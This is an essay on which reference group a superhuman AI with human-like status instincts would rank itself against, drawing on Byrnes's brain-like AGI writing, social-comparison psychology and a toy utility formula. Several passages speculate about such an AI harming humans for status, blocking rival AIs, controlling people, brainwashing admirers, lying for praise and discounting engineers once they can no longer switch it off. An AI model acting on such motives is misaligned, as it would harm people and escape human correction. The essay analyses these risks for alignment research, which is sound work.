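# Whom a superhuman AI with human-like status instincts would measure itself against

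## Status, reference groups and the kind of AI in question

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, and people judge their own by comparing themselves with some people and ignoring the rest. A tennis player who wins her club championship every summer ranks high at her club, but with the same skill she would rank near the bottom in the qualifying round of a professional tournament. Whether she thinks of herself as a good player depends a great deal on which players she compares herself with.

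Some researchers want to give future AI systems motives like those that human social instincts produce. Those instincts also produce a wish for status. An AI far more capable than any person, with such a wish, might measure itself against humans, other AIs, its own copies, or nobody. One hope is that an AI that competed for status only with other AIs would leave humans alone. No such AI exists to study, so the evidence on this is indirect and comes from psychology, animal research, records of human conflict and tests on present-day language models.

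### Prestige, dominance and the status drive

People who defer to someone out of admiration are responding to *prestige*, and those who defer out of fear are responding to *dominance*. In *Social status part 2/2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the two with examples from the blogger Scott Alexander. An employee who hates her boss but obeys to avoid being fired is responding to dominance. A rock star has prestige, because fans want his autograph even though he has no power over them. Byrnes thinks of these as caricatures, and some behaviour fits neither. An employee who flatters the boss in a calculated bid for favours may neither fear nor admire the boss.

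He also gives a reason why status is hard to share. He adopts another blogger's definition of status as a tacit understanding of how far someone can take the lead in a given setting before others push back. In his toy model, the two parties' shares of leading have to add up to 100%, so if Alice and Beth both want 60%, one of them will be disappointed.

Psychologists often define status more narrowly. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines it as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, as distinct from power and financial success. This report uses the wider sense, which includes dominance, because a machine might frighten people without winning their admiration. Using the narrower definition, the paper reviews the research and concludes that the desire for status is a fundamental motive, partly because people's self-esteem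 and health appear to depend on how much status others give them. *Striving for superiority*, by Anderson and Hildreth, goes further and argues that people want more respect than others get, not just respect, which, if correct, means that a status-seeker needs somebody to outrank.

A *status drive* is a motive to have standing for its own sake, whereas any competent planner could want standing because people who have it get their way. Byrnes compares the two motives to different reasons for avoiding danger. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, while many avoid large spiders they know to be harmless because the fear is innate. Both mechanisms keep people away from cliffs, and Byrnes thinks both also lead people to pursue standing.

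His evidence for an innate status drive is informal. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he points out that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. He adds that he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to learn the same of an obscure bureaucrat, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career. This is introspection, though most readers will probably recognise the feeling. Whether the drive is innate matters for an AI because a merely calculated interest in status should lapse once the AI has a quicker way to achieve its goals, while an innate drive would persist.

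### Where the idea of a reference group comes from

The term "reference group" comes from Herbert Hyman's 1942 dissertation, *The Psychology of Status*, which studied how individuals judge their own position. In his lecture *Reflections on Reference Groups*, Hyman (1960) recalled starting from the idea that a researcher cannot decide in advance whom people compare themselves with. There are too many possible groups, including imagined ones, so researchers have to find out which groups people use.

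More than half of his subjects showed signs of comparing themselves with particular individuals, rather than with a class or profession as a sociologist might have expected. According to the encyclopedia article *Reference Groups*, a few said that they compared themselves with nobody because they found the practice ideologically distasteful. That answer deserves some suspicion, since people don't always report their own vanity accurately. Still, it makes comparing oneself with nobody a possibility to consider for humans as well as for machines.

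Hyman's everyday example was education in America in 1960. Old people who had never gone to college did not feel very deprived, since few people their age had gone. Young people without a degree might feel degraded, while those who had one gained little distinction from it. This reasoning assumes that people compare themselves with their own age group, and Hyman said it would be far better to measure this than assume it.

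In 1952 the psychologist Harold Kelley distinguished two functions of a reference group. People can judge themselves against the group, or they can take their norms, attitudes and values from it. *Reference Groups* notes that one group may serve both functions, but a person may also use a different group for each. For example, a law student may take her opinions and manners from practising lawyers but compare her marks with those of her classmates.

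In discussing an AI's rivals, we use "reference group" to mean those against whom an agent ranks itself. Kelley distinguishes this from a group that supplies an agent's norms. The two are easy to confuse, but an AI that learned from human writing could absorb human norms wholesale and still never rank itself against a human being.

The sociologist Theodore Kemper added another category in 1968, the audience group. According to EBSCO's *Reference Groups and Role Models*, an audience in his scheme may reward and recognise people or reject or ignore them, and people try to live up to the values they attribute to it. Here, an AI's *audience* simply means those whose esteem it wants, whether or not it ranks itself against them.

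### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can figure things out and get things done in all kinds of areas, roughly as well as capable people can. *Brain-like AGI* is Byrnes's name for a hypothetical version that learns the way the human brain does. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system uses trial, prediction and planning to learn how to get more of a numerical reward. Programmers write the reward function, the code that sets the reward, and can put whatever they like in it. The human counterpart is our innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Today's language models differ in that they learn first by predicting text.

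Byrnes expects that the first brain-like AGI would by default be a "ruthless sociopath", a machine that pursues its reward with complete indifference to people. He regards the reward function as by far the most important place to intervene, but it is hard to know what to write there. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* describes two approaches. Programmers could pick a goal and try to install it more or less directly, though there is no example in nature of a general intelligence controlled that way. Or they could work out which innate drives lead humans to behave kindly, at least some of the time, and build an edited version of those drives into the machine. Humans show that this second approach is possible, but their example is not very reassuring. Byrnes cites a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues that proposes copying the instincts and then raising the AGI in a loving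 human family.

Byrnes would leave status-seeking out of an AGI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists it with teenage angst and bloodlust as something designers probably do not want. But leaving it out may not be simple.

*Social drives 2* (2025) traces the wish for admiration to Approval Reward, an innate reward that people get when someone they like or admire thinks well of them. He thinks the same reward also produces the desire to help and the habit of following norms, which are the traits the designers want. He used to think that the wish to be admired had its own drive. If he is right now, a programmer who copies Approval Reward into an AI to make it helpful will also give it a desire for prestige, unless someone finds a way to separate the two. He believes that some good and bad drives can be separated, such as compassion and schadenfreude, but warns in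 *Two paths forward* that others may be "profoundly inextricable".

Training could make things worse. Byrnes imagines an AGI that learns to want the approval of one man, Hugh. Hugh will sometimes approve of honest work and sometimes of work that only looks honest, and his approval is the only thing these cases have in common. Because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, Byrnes expects this route to produce "more of a conventional status drive", in a machine that would lie and cheat for praise. He also expects commercial and political competition in a world with many AGIs to favour selfish and ruthless versions over generous ones, whatever the first designers intended.

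Much of this is one researcher's theory, and he acknowledges that neuroscientists have not yet found some of the cell groups it requires. But the worry would still apply if most of the theory were wrong, as long as helpfulness and the desire for admiration come from the same mechanism in humans and engineers copy that mechanism in AI.

Even if Byrnes is right, it is uncertain whether such a copy would want subjects to rule or rivals to compete with. Approval Reward leads to prestige-seeking, and he has suggested that a separate drive produces the wish to be feared, so an AGI with Approval Reward and little else might want admirers more than subjects. It might also not want rivals, because Approval Reward as he describes it requires only somebody who thinks well of the agent. The competitiveness that Anderson and Hildreth report in people would need another source, perhaps the fact that two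 parties cannot both take the lead.

### Three roles for humans

Byrnes describes an office scene in which the chief executive is in town and emails two employees, Alice and Beth, for a restaurant suggestion. Each has a favourite pizzeria that her friends have always loved, and each would like to be the one who replies, because the chief executive will be grateful to whoever sent the tip. Alice and Beth are competing only with each other. The chief executive is the person they want to impress, and everyone else in the building is irrelevant to the contest.

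Humans could belong to the reference group of a superhuman AI with a status drive, as Beth belongs to Alice's. They could be its audience, or they could be *outsiders*, people the AI does not rank itself against and whose esteem it does not want.

A person's rivals can be different from the audience whose opinion they care about. Alice can want to reply before Beth does without caring what Beth thinks of her. The audience need not even exist. Byrnes observes that some people act with an eye to how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. These people aren't trying to outrank the figure they have in mind. William James made a similar observation in 1890, in a passage that Hyman quotes, about a man who defies his family and his club and is encouraged by the thought of better judges elsewhere.

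In Byrnes's example, thirteen-year-olds think seventeen-year-olds are awesome and copy them, but find forty-year-olds irrelevant and ignore their norms.

A case with a wider gap comes from colonial east Africa. An ethnographer recorded in 1955 that the Amba worked for Europeans for much less than they charged employers from another tribe. *Reference Groups* repeats the explanation they gave, which was that Europeans were so far above them socially that comparison was "out of the question", so a little more European wealth didn't change the Amba's relative standing. People under colonial rule may have had other reasons to accept low pay, and to give an ethnographer a tactful answer. If the explanation was sincere, it fits the psychologist Leon Festinger's claim that people compare themselves less with others the more those others differ from them. Unlike the Amba, though, a superhuman AI would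 be on the upper side of the gap.

The roles can also overlap. Two brothers may each want to beat the other and be admired by him, and humans could likewise be both an AI's reference group and its audience. Humans also wouldn't all need to have the same role. If an AI picked out individuals, as most of Hyman's subjects did, it might crave the respect of a few engineers and have no interest in anyone else.

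Two questions remain. One is which role humans would have. Hyman advised investigating, but there is no AGI to study, so the best substitute is to look at how people, animals and existing AI systems settle on their rivals and judges.

The other question is how safe humans would be in each role. Even as a wanted audience they might be harmed. The pessimist in one of Byrnes's imaginary dialogues predicts that a superintelligence that craved admiration would brainwash humans into adoring fans. As outsiders, humans might escape a conflict between AIs or be harmed by it. The hope that humans would be safe if AIs competed only with one another therefore assumes that humans would be outsiders and that outsiders would come to no harm.

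## What theories of comparison predict for an agent with no equal

Aristotle held that people compete with those who are near them in time, place and standing. His *Rhetoric*, a handbook on persuasion from the fourth century BC, describes envy as pain at the good fortune of equals, meaning people alike in such things as birth, age, wealth and reputation. People feel it even when they have no hope of gaining anything themselves. He says nobody competes with men who lived a hundred centuries ago, with the dead or the unborn, or with people who live near the Pillars of Hercules (the Strait of Gibraltar, roughly the end of the world to a Greek). People also don't compete with those far above or far below them. Humans would be far below a superhuman AI, so an AI whose envy worked this way would not envy them.

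Aristotle adds that people compete with those who want the same things, such as a prize or a lover, and quotes the saying "Potter against potter". Nearness alone does not make two people rivals. A potter and a banker, for example, can be equally rich without competing with each other.

In *Of malice and envy*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume tried to explain why we compare ourselves most with people near our own level. He thought people judge most things by comparison. If a man warms one hand and cools the other, the same water will feel cold to the first hand and hot to the second. In the same way, another person's happiness makes our own look smaller. Hume thought this effect was weaker when the gap was very wide, which is why a common soldier envies his sergeant or corporal more than his general. He argued that comparison needs some link between the two things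 in the mind, and that a great disproportion either breaks the link or weakens its effect.

A difference in kind can also prevent comparison. Poets do not usually envy philosophers, or poets of another country or age. A Welsh horse looks smaller beside a Flemish one, but not beside a mountain. Humans would differ from a superhuman AI in ability, as a soldier does from a general, and perhaps also in kind, as a horse does from a mountain.

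Unlike Hume's soldier, however, the AI would be comparing itself with inferiors, and Hume's account of that case is less comforting. He says people want still more distance from their inferiors and feel a kind of envy when those inferiors start to catch up. He also says that the great take extra pleasure in their authority when they compare themselves with their slaves. The gap between master and slave is about as wide as a society can make it, so by his own rule it should have ended the comparison. He explains that the situation itself presents the comparison, presumably because the slave is in the room, obeying orders. An AI that gave people orders all day would have the same reminder.

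Aristotle says that people who have almost everything are prone to envy because they think everyone else is taking what belongs to them.

But people can be generous towards those they do not compete with. Hume observed that travellers praised the Chinese and Persians lavishly while belittling neighbouring nations that might rival their own country. He also cited historians' remark that a party in a civil war would sooner call in a foreign enemy than submit to its fellow citizens. If an AI with this habit were losing to another AI, it might prefer that humans win.

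### Festinger's hypotheses

Leon Festinger, whose similarity hypothesis seemed to fit the Amba, turned observations of this sort into a theory that psychologists could test. *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) starts from the hypothesis that humans have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. Suls and Miller (1977), in *Social Comparison Processes*, set out the rest of the theory, of which these parts matter here:

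- People prefer objective tests and turn to other people when they have none (Hypothesis II). With neither, their view of themselves is unstable.
- The tendency to compare oneself with someone decreases as the difference in opinion or ability increases (Hypothesis III, the similarity hypothesis). Given a range of people, a person will choose someone close to his own level. If only very different people are available, he cannot judge himself precisely.
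- People want to do better and better in their abilities, though there is little such upward drive in the case of opinions (Hypothesis IV).
- If someone very different also differs in ways that fit the gap, the tendency to stop comparing is stronger (Hypothesis VIII).

Festinger's similarity hypothesis holds that people compare themselves with others of similar ability because they learn more from those comparisons. A man can find out whether he can shoot squirrels with an air rifle by trying, but to find out whether he is a good guitarist, he has to listen to other guitarists, and he will learn little from hearing a beginner. A superhuman AI would likewise learn almost nothing about its own ability from beating a human at algebra.

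The upward drive makes each person aim to be slightly better than the people he compares himself with, which they cannot all achieve at once. Festinger concluded that competition over abilities never ends, even in a group whose members have become very alike. On this account, two AIs of nearly equal ability would keep competing indefinitely.

The drive in Hypothesis I is to find out how good one is, which differs from a drive for status. An AI could measure many of its abilities on problems with known answers, without comparing itself with anyone. But status depends on what others think, so it has no objective test. An AI with only the drive in Hypothesis I might therefore be content to ignore everyone, but it might not be if it had a status drive.

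People also compare themselves with others to feel better, and then they don't always choose someone similar. Suls and Miller describe a 1966 experiment by Karl Hakmiller in which people received an unexpectedly high score on a supposed test of hostility towards their parents. Those who had been told this hostility was bad were more inclined to look at the score of the worst-off person in the group. An AI that kept losing to other AIs might find similar comfort in looking at humans.

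### Similar in what respect?

An encyclopedia article also called *Social Comparison Processes* quotes a psychologist's description of Festinger's paper as a "masterpiece of ambiguity". The most important ambiguity for a superhuman AI is the meaning of "similar".

George Goethals and John Darley pointed out in 1977 that the similarity hypothesis, read literally, is paradoxical. People are supposed to compare themselves with someone to find out how that person did, but to pick someone with a similar score, they would already have to know that score. Goethals and Darley proposed that people look for someone who *ought* to do about as well as they do, judging by attributes that affect performance. For example, a fifty-year-old who swims twice a week can pick out other occasional swimmers her age before seeing anyone's times.

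If "similar" means similar in ability, a superhuman agent's reference group excludes humans. If it means similar in related attributes, whether humans are included depends on which attributes the agent considers. Computing power and speed of thought would make humans even less eligible, because they explain the gap in ability and Hypothesis VIII therefore applies. Speaking the same languages, learning from the same books and working on the same problems might make humans eligible. An AGI raised in a human family, as Jilk and colleagues proposed, would have a good deal in common with the family's children.

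A 1954 experiment suggests that people compete less with someone far ahead of them when they have an explanation for the lead. Hoffman, Festinger and Lawrence had groups of three compete in a bargaining task, in which one member secretly worked for the experimenters and scored considerably better than the others. Suls and Miller report that people who believed all three were about equally intelligent kept competing against him. Those who believed one of the three was superior competed much less with him and more with each other, and they showed him no hostility. The experiment shows only how people behave towards a superior, not whether winners lose interest in losers, because the man in the lead was acting a part.

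Goethals and Darley also considered what people learn from the result of a comparison. A win by someone with an obvious advantage is little evidence of talent, because the advantage explains it, while doing as well as an opponent who has an obvious advantage is good evidence. An adult takes no pride in beating a six-year-old at chess but would certainly notice losing to one. By the same reasoning, an AI might ignore humans while it was winning and start comparing itself with them the first time it lost.

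The evidence on related attributes is mixed. A 1997 study by Kulik and Gump, summarised in the encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes*, found that these attributes affected people's comparisons only when they did not know how they had performed relative to one another. An AI would have plenty of information about human performance, which suggests that it would not compare itself with humans. But the article also cites a 1989 review by Joanne Wood, according to which people compare themselves with others of their own sex even when sex has nothing to do with the ability in question. If an AI inherited that habit, even an irrelevant resemblance might be enough to make it compare itself with humans.

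Noba's *Social Comparison*, a psychology teaching text, says that a professional athlete is far more likely to compare herself with other professionals than with an amateur. This could be because amateurs are slower or because they belong to a different group, and everyday examples seldom show which. Contact may matter as well. According to *Agency and Communion in Social Comparison* (2020), experiments in which people rank themselves against strangers' test scores give a narrow picture of ordinary life, where about half of comparisons happen during an interaction with the other person. An AI that spent its days talking to humans would have many occasions to compare itself with them.

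### Tesser on closeness and relevance

In the 1980s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser developed a theory of when another person's success is painful. In his self-evaluation maintenance model, this depends on how close the other person is, how well that person performs, and how relevant the activity is to one's picture of oneself. If a violinist's brother wins a swimming medal, she can enjoy the reflected glory, and the closer they are, the more of it she gets. If he wins a violin competition that she also entered, closeness makes his win more painful.

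In Tesser's model, she can reduce the pain by seeing less of her brother, deciding that the violin no longer matters to her, practising harder, or making it harder for him to do well. Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested the last possibility in 1980 with a word game in which players gave clues to a friend and to strangers. When players thought the game measured something important, they tended to give the strangers the easier clues.

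Closeness in this model includes shared origins and contact, so an AI might well be close to the people who built it. Thinking would presumably be relevant to its self-image. But the model predicts pain only when the other person does better, and a superhuman AI would seldom meet a human who thought better than it did.

A superhuman AI might often meet humans who were ahead of it in ways other than ability. The engineers who supervised it could have the authority to correct it or switch it off, and if it wanted authority, they would have more than it did. In most experiments on comparison, only a score is at stake, so ability determines standing. In a laboratory that ran a superhuman AI, the AI might have far more ability than its supervisors but lower standing. Aristotle writes that we envy, among others, people who have what we ought to have, and an AI might see its supervisors that way.

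### Putting weights on rivals

A small formula shows how much depends on the meaning of "similar". Suppose that the satisfaction of an agent *i* is

U_i = x_i + a × Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)

where x_i is the agent's level of whatever it takes pride in, x_j is the level of another agent *j*, and a is how much *i* cares about comparison in general. The weight w_ij is how much *i* cares about its position relative to *j* in particular. Anyone with a weight of zero is outside the reference group.

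If the weights are fixed, lowering *j* by one point raises U_i by a × w_ij. If the agent raises itself by one point, U_i rises by 1 + a × Σ_j w_ij, since it gains on everyone at once. Aristotle calls it emulation when people try to get a good thing for themselves, and envy when they try to stop a neighbour having it. The agent has a motive for both, and it will choose whichever brings more satisfaction for the effort.

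In an invented example, an AGI has an ability of 1000, a rival AI has 980 and a human has 100. If the weight on each comparison is w = exp(−gap/50), every additional 50 points of gap in ability cuts the weight to about 37% of its previous value. The rival is 20 points away and has a weight of exp(−0.4), about 0.67. The human is 900 points away and has a weight of exp(−18), about 0.000000015. The AGI therefore gains about 44 million times as much from taking a point off the rival as from taking a point off the human.

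If the AGI sets its weights by category, ability drops out of the calculation and the result depends entirely on the category:

| Rule for the weight | Rival AI at 980 | Human at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in ability, exp(−gap/50) | 0.67 | 0.000000015 |
| 1 for every AI, 0 for everything else | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for anything that uses language | 1 | 1 |

Under the language rule, lowering the human's score by a point is worth exactly as much as lowering the rival's, and it would be much easier, since the rival could defend itself. Even if using language gave a weight of only 0.01, the human's weight would still be about 650,000 times what it is under the ability rule.

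The AGI's own copies would equal it in ability and share every related attribute, so all three rules in the table give them a weight of 1. That makes them its most natural rivals, unless it counts a copy as itself. Aristotle's chapter quotes a line of verse saying that kin can be jealous of kin.

The ability rule adds up weights over everyone, so even tiny weights can matter in total. Eight billion people at 100 have a combined weight of about 120, against 0.67 for the rival. Lowering all of humanity by one point would then be worth about 180 times as much to the AGI as lowering the rival by one point. This result disappears if the weights shrink faster, as exp(−gap/30), because humanity's combined weight is then less than 0.001. It also disappears if the AGI thinks of humanity as one competitor. Nobody knows how a copied instinct would behave on either point, so a tiny weight for each person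 does not by itself make people safe as a group.

The prediction also depends on whether the AGI can foresee changes in the weights it gives to comparisons. Under the ability rule, the satisfaction it gets from one inferior is a × gap × exp(−gap/50), which increases until the gap is 50 and then declines, because the AGI gives less weight to more distant rivals. An AGI that took this into account would want its rival 50 points behind, and would even gain by raising humans from 100 to 950. This odd result is a reason not to take the formula literally, though a chess champion probably does get more satisfaction from narrowly beating a grandmaster than from crushing a beginner.

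### Rank and gap

The formula assumes *gap-based comparison*, in which an agent cares how far above others it is. In *rank-based comparison*, an agent cares only how many others it is above. The Greek biographer Plutarch tells of Julius Caesar passing a poor village in the Alps and saying he would rather be first there than second in Rome. A man who meant this would care about rank, since being first in the village would bring him little else.

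An agent that cares only about rank is satisfied once it is first. The AGI, at 1000, is already first, and pushing the rival down from 980 to 500 would not change the AGI's rank. The rival, however, would move up a place if it could take 21 points off the AGI. Neither has anything to gain by lowering a human, because humans already rank below both.

An AGI that ranks first today may not rank first next year. If the rival closes the gap by five points a month, it will draw level in four months, and an AGI that plans ahead will want to act before then. A human closing the gap at the same rate would need fifteen years. An AGI that cared only about rank might ignore individual humans, even if they were in its reference group, as long as it saw no prospect of them overtaking it.

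Gap-based comparison has no such resting point, because taking another point off someone with a positive weight is worth as much to the agent as the last one, however far ahead it already is. The worst combination for humans is an AI that compares itself by gap and sets its weights by a category that includes them. Hume's remark that people want still more distance from their inferiors suggests that human instincts are at least partly gap-based. Festinger's upward drive falls between the two kinds of comparison, because people in his theory want to be slightly better than those they compare themselves with, and then find that the others want the same.

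### A lone agent

An AI with no rival would be in the position of a man whom the psychologist Roland Radloff imagined in 1966. In the passage that Suls and Miller quote, the man's worst performance is better than anyone else's best, and there are no objective standards. Radloff thought that such a man would have great difficulty telling his better efforts from his worse ones.

Radloff then tested people on a pursuit rotor, a device that requires them to keep a pointer on a moving target. Those far above or below average judged their own performance less accurately and less consistently than average performers did. The difference disappeared when they learned that others had performed at a similar level. This supports Festinger's claim that people without peers have an unstable view of themselves. A lone AI might avoid this problem by keeping good records, but it couldn't use them to learn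 its standing.

Festinger's theory gives two answers on whether the lone agent would compare itself with humans. The similarity hypothesis predicts that an agent very far from everyone else in ability would hardly compare itself with anyone. But the theory also predicts that people given a range of others to choose from will pick someone close to their own ability, and the closest minds available to the lone agent might be human.

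In the formula, the difference is whether the weights must add up to a fixed total. If they don't have to, removing the rival leaves the human's weight at 0.000000015. If they must add up to 1, removing the rival raises the human's weight from almost 0 to 1. The AI would then leave humans out of its comparisons only while it had a closer rival, and would start measuring itself against them once it had defeated the last one.

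An AI with no equal could also compare itself with its own past. The psychologist Stuart Albert called this temporal comparison in 1977, and the encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes* describes it as "now versus then". Hume had noticed that remembering past pleasures makes people uneasy when they have nothing equal in the present. Plutarch says that Caesar, late in his life, competed with himself as if he were another man, always trying to outdo what he had already done. Nobody loses such a contest, but because it never ends, an AI that had to surpass last year's achievements every year would need more and more resources.

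Caesar compared himself with Alexander the Great, which contradicts Aristotle's view that nobody competes with the dead. The Roman biographer Suetonius relates that Caesar, as a junior official in Spain, saw a statue of Alexander in a temple at Gades (modern Cádiz) and sighed because he had done nothing memorable at an age when Alexander had already conquered the world. He then asked to be released from his post so that he could look for something greater to do in Rome. In Plutarch's version, he was reading about Alexander and burst into tears.

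The story of Caesar comparing himself to Alexander shows that a rival need not be alive, present or able to notice. But Caesar also had many living rivals, so the story does not show that a person with none would turn to the dead. A lone AI could measure itself against Newton or an imagined superior being. Newton's record is fixed, and a superhuman AI might surpass it quickly. After that, an AI that cared about rank would gain nothing more by competing with him. An imagined superior would remain a rival for longer because the AI could keep imagining it as more capable.

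An agent with no equal could therefore settle on comparing itself with nobody, but only under certain conditions. It could do so if it merely wanted to know how good it was and had objective tests, or if its interest in comparison faded as the gap in ability grew. This would be harder for an agent with a status drive, because status depends on how others see the agent. The drive might fade for lack of a suitable object, as people can lose interest in a sport when there is nobody left to play against. Or the agent might settle for the available audience and competitors, who would be human. None of the theories was designed to predict which would happen, because no human has ever been that far from everyone else in ability.

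A lone agent might also want to create rivals or prevent them. In the formula, with weights set by ability, a new AI at 980 would add about 13a to the satisfaction of the AGI at 1000, and a new AI at 1020 would subtract the same amount. A gap-based agent would thus have a status motive to create rivals it was sure to beat and to prevent any that might beat it. An agent that cared about how many others it outranked would gain from creating almost any inferior. An agent that cared only about being first would gain nothing from new rivals and could lose its place to one, so it would only have a motive to prevent them.

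If the AI was confident that it could limit the abilities of any AIs it built, it could surround itself with opponents who always lost, and perhaps with admirers. Without that confidence, it would be safer to allow no rivals. Any capable planner has a practical reason to prevent a powerful competitor from appearing, and a status motive would add to it. Humans would be the most likely to build such a competitor, so a lone AI might want to control what people did even if it had never thought of comparing itself with them.

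## How a copied status instinct would recognise a peer

Theories of comparison assume that people can recognise other people, but a machine given a copy of human status instincts would need some way to identify which things those instincts apply to. This is *peer detection*, and Byrnes has spent several years trying to work out how human brains do it.

### Why status is too abstract to be an innate goal

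In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines feeling hurt when an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He learned everything he needed to understand the remark, including who Rita is, during his own life, and his brain stores it as unlabelled patterns of activity. His genes contain no information about Rita, so they cannot have connected those particular neurons to a feeling of hurt. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and any innate social drive has to overcome it.

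Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive to lead, to dominate or to imitate the successful, because an innate drive has to start from something simple enough for genes to specify. *Social status part 2/2* says such proposals are "at the wrong level" to be plausible as neuroscience. Byrnes thinks the pursuit of status is learned, and that it develops from separate wishes to be admired and to be feared.

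*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* takes the opposite view. The signs of status differ enormously between cultures and keep changing, yet people still pursue status, even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. The essay takes this as a sign that evolution can sometimes give a creature an abstract goal and leave it to use its intelligence to work out what counts as achieving that goal.

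Byrnes replies with the example of a boy who at lunch wants to sit at the cool kids' table and at dinner dreams of being a film star. The boy may not have any concept that connects the two wishes. Some circuit deep in his brain only has to mark both imagined futures as desirable. Byrnes thinks people first learn to enjoy approval face to face, then come to enjoy it in similar situations, such as on forums.

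Both accounts predict that people will seek prestige in unlikely places, so it is hard to tell from everyday behaviour which is right. Their predictions differ more for machines. An AI with an abstract concept of standing could seek it among other machines that have no faces or voices. If Byrnes is right, the AI's audience would depend much more on what its detectors responded to and whom it met while it was learning.

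### From a face to a feeling of pride

Byrnes describes the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part with genetically specified circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part produces innate drives such as hunger. It has some crude detectors but no concept of particular people or of politics.

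Some of these detectors respond to spiders or snakes. Others respond to people, through their faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. The detectors for people are not very selective. Research suggests that the brainstem's face detector mostly responds to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. When any detector for people fires, it raises what Byrnes calls a "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).

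Learning then extends the flag to situations where nobody is visible. Someone who fears spiders gets nervous when told there is one behind him, because his brain has learned which thoughts go with the sight of a spider. Similarly, a letter from a friend can raise the flag without a face or a voice.

Next, the brain has to detect what the other person feels. Suppose I notice my boss, Zoe. Byrnes proposes that the flag makes me stop attending to my own body for a fraction of a second. If the idea of stress is active in my mind at that moment, it probably comes from my impression of Zoe. The innate circuits already have a signal for my own stress, so they can react to hers. They can't react to what she sees or thinks. For example, the hypothalamus can't use the fact that she is looking at a saxophone.

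If Zoe seems pleased and I regard her as a friend, I get a reward. If I regard her as an enemy, her pleasure is unpleasant to me. The size of the reaction depends on how much she stirs me up, which Byrnes calls arousal and which tracks how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. He gives no equation, but a simplified version would be

reward = D × F × A × P

where D is 1 if the flag is up and 0 if it isn't, F is positive for friends and negative for enemies, A is arousal, and P is how pleased the other person seems, with displeasure counting as negative.

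The formula so far covers sympathy and spite but not esteem, which Byrnes explains by when the detectors fire. They fire most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face me or says "hey", and at those moments that person is thinking about me. Most of my practice with people's feelings therefore involves feelings about me, so I learn to want people to be pleased with me in particular. This is how Byrnes explains Approval Reward, which he thinks also makes people seek credit and avoid blame. He explains pride as a weaker dose of the same reward that comes from imagining someone's approval, which he thinks people do constantly, perhaps thousands of times a day.

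The timing would give engineers some control. Byrnes expects that an AGI which watched many videos of people could develop sympathy for them but no Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is reacting to the viewer. This would separate sympathy from the wish for admiration, but he thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a superintelligence that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

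Approval Reward makes us want other people's approval, but rivalry needs something more. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives a deliberately crude sketch of what that could be: if I am not happy and notice that someone else is, I get a negative reward. This envy circuit would detect the other person's happiness through the same signal that Approval Reward uses. The drive to have people fear us would work similarly, with a reward when the other person seems frightened or submissive. So if an AI's detectors never fired in response to humans, it would have no innate reason to want their praise, envy their success or enjoy their fear.

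Byrnes is most confident about the detectors and the learning that extends them, and fairly happy with the idea about reading feelings. He calls the particular circuits for compassion and approval speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### Whose approval counts

A compliment that might barely matter coming from a stranger can change someone's life when it comes from a hero. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration and worked endlessly for it, but he hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him and visited regularly.

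In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes proposed that another person's admiration is rewarding in proportion to how much we like or admire that person. He now thinks it depends on how important and high-stakes dealing with the person feels, provided we don't see them as an enemy. For example, he feels equally friendly towards his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to his boss. We may even have an innate reaction to tall people, because a tall person could beat us up. He calls the people whose approval counts "friends and idols", as shorthand for the combination of friendliness and arousal.

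The two explanations usually make the same predictions about humans, because we tend to feel that a lot is at stake with people we admire. They could make different predictions about a superhuman AI that found humans unimpressive, though Byrnes was explaining human behaviour, so applying his explanations to an AI is inference. Under his older explanation, such an AI would care little about any human's approval. It might want another AI's approval and treat people as his son treated the four-year-old. Under the newer one, an engineer who could switch the AI off would matter a good deal to it, even if she seemed slow, but a stranger with no power over it would not.

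If the AI became able to stop anyone from switching it off, less would be at stake in dealing with the engineer, and her approval could stop mattering to it at about the time she lost her power over it. Habit might delay this, as a grown man may still want the approval of a father who can no longer punish him. Programmers could also set the arousal term themselves, so that humans always seemed important to the AI.

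*Valence & Liking / Admiring* suggests another way human praise might become less rewarding. People may get used to being admired, so that only more admiration than usual feels good. An AI that a hundred million users thanked every day might soon need something else to feel good. Byrnes offered this as a possibility, in an essay he now regards as mostly out of date.

Criticism could also lead the AI to stop counting humans as part of its audience. Byrnes points out that disapproval doesn't hurt if we ignore the critic, regard him as an enemy, think him unimportant or convince ourselves that he is pleased. Because disapproval is unpleasant, people have a motive to do one of these things. He thinks this partly explains why there are flatterers at court, since powerful people can choose their company and prefer people who make them feel good. An AI whose supervisors corrected it all day would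 have a motive to decide that they didn't matter.

On this account, billions of people who each matter very little to the agent would not necessarily matter a great deal together. The reward arrives when the agent thinks about somebody, so people it never thinks about contribute nothing, and the tiny amounts would not simply add up. But the agent can also think of "everyone" at once, as a politician does on election night, and the mechanism leaves open how strongly it would react to a crowd.

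### Missing humans and counting teddy bears

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two errors that peer detection could make. The AGI might fail to count humans as peers, and then care as little about their welfare as most people care about the welfare of bacteria. Or it might count too many things as peers. If it cared about teddy bears, for example, it could use resources on their supposed welfare that it might otherwise have used to help people.

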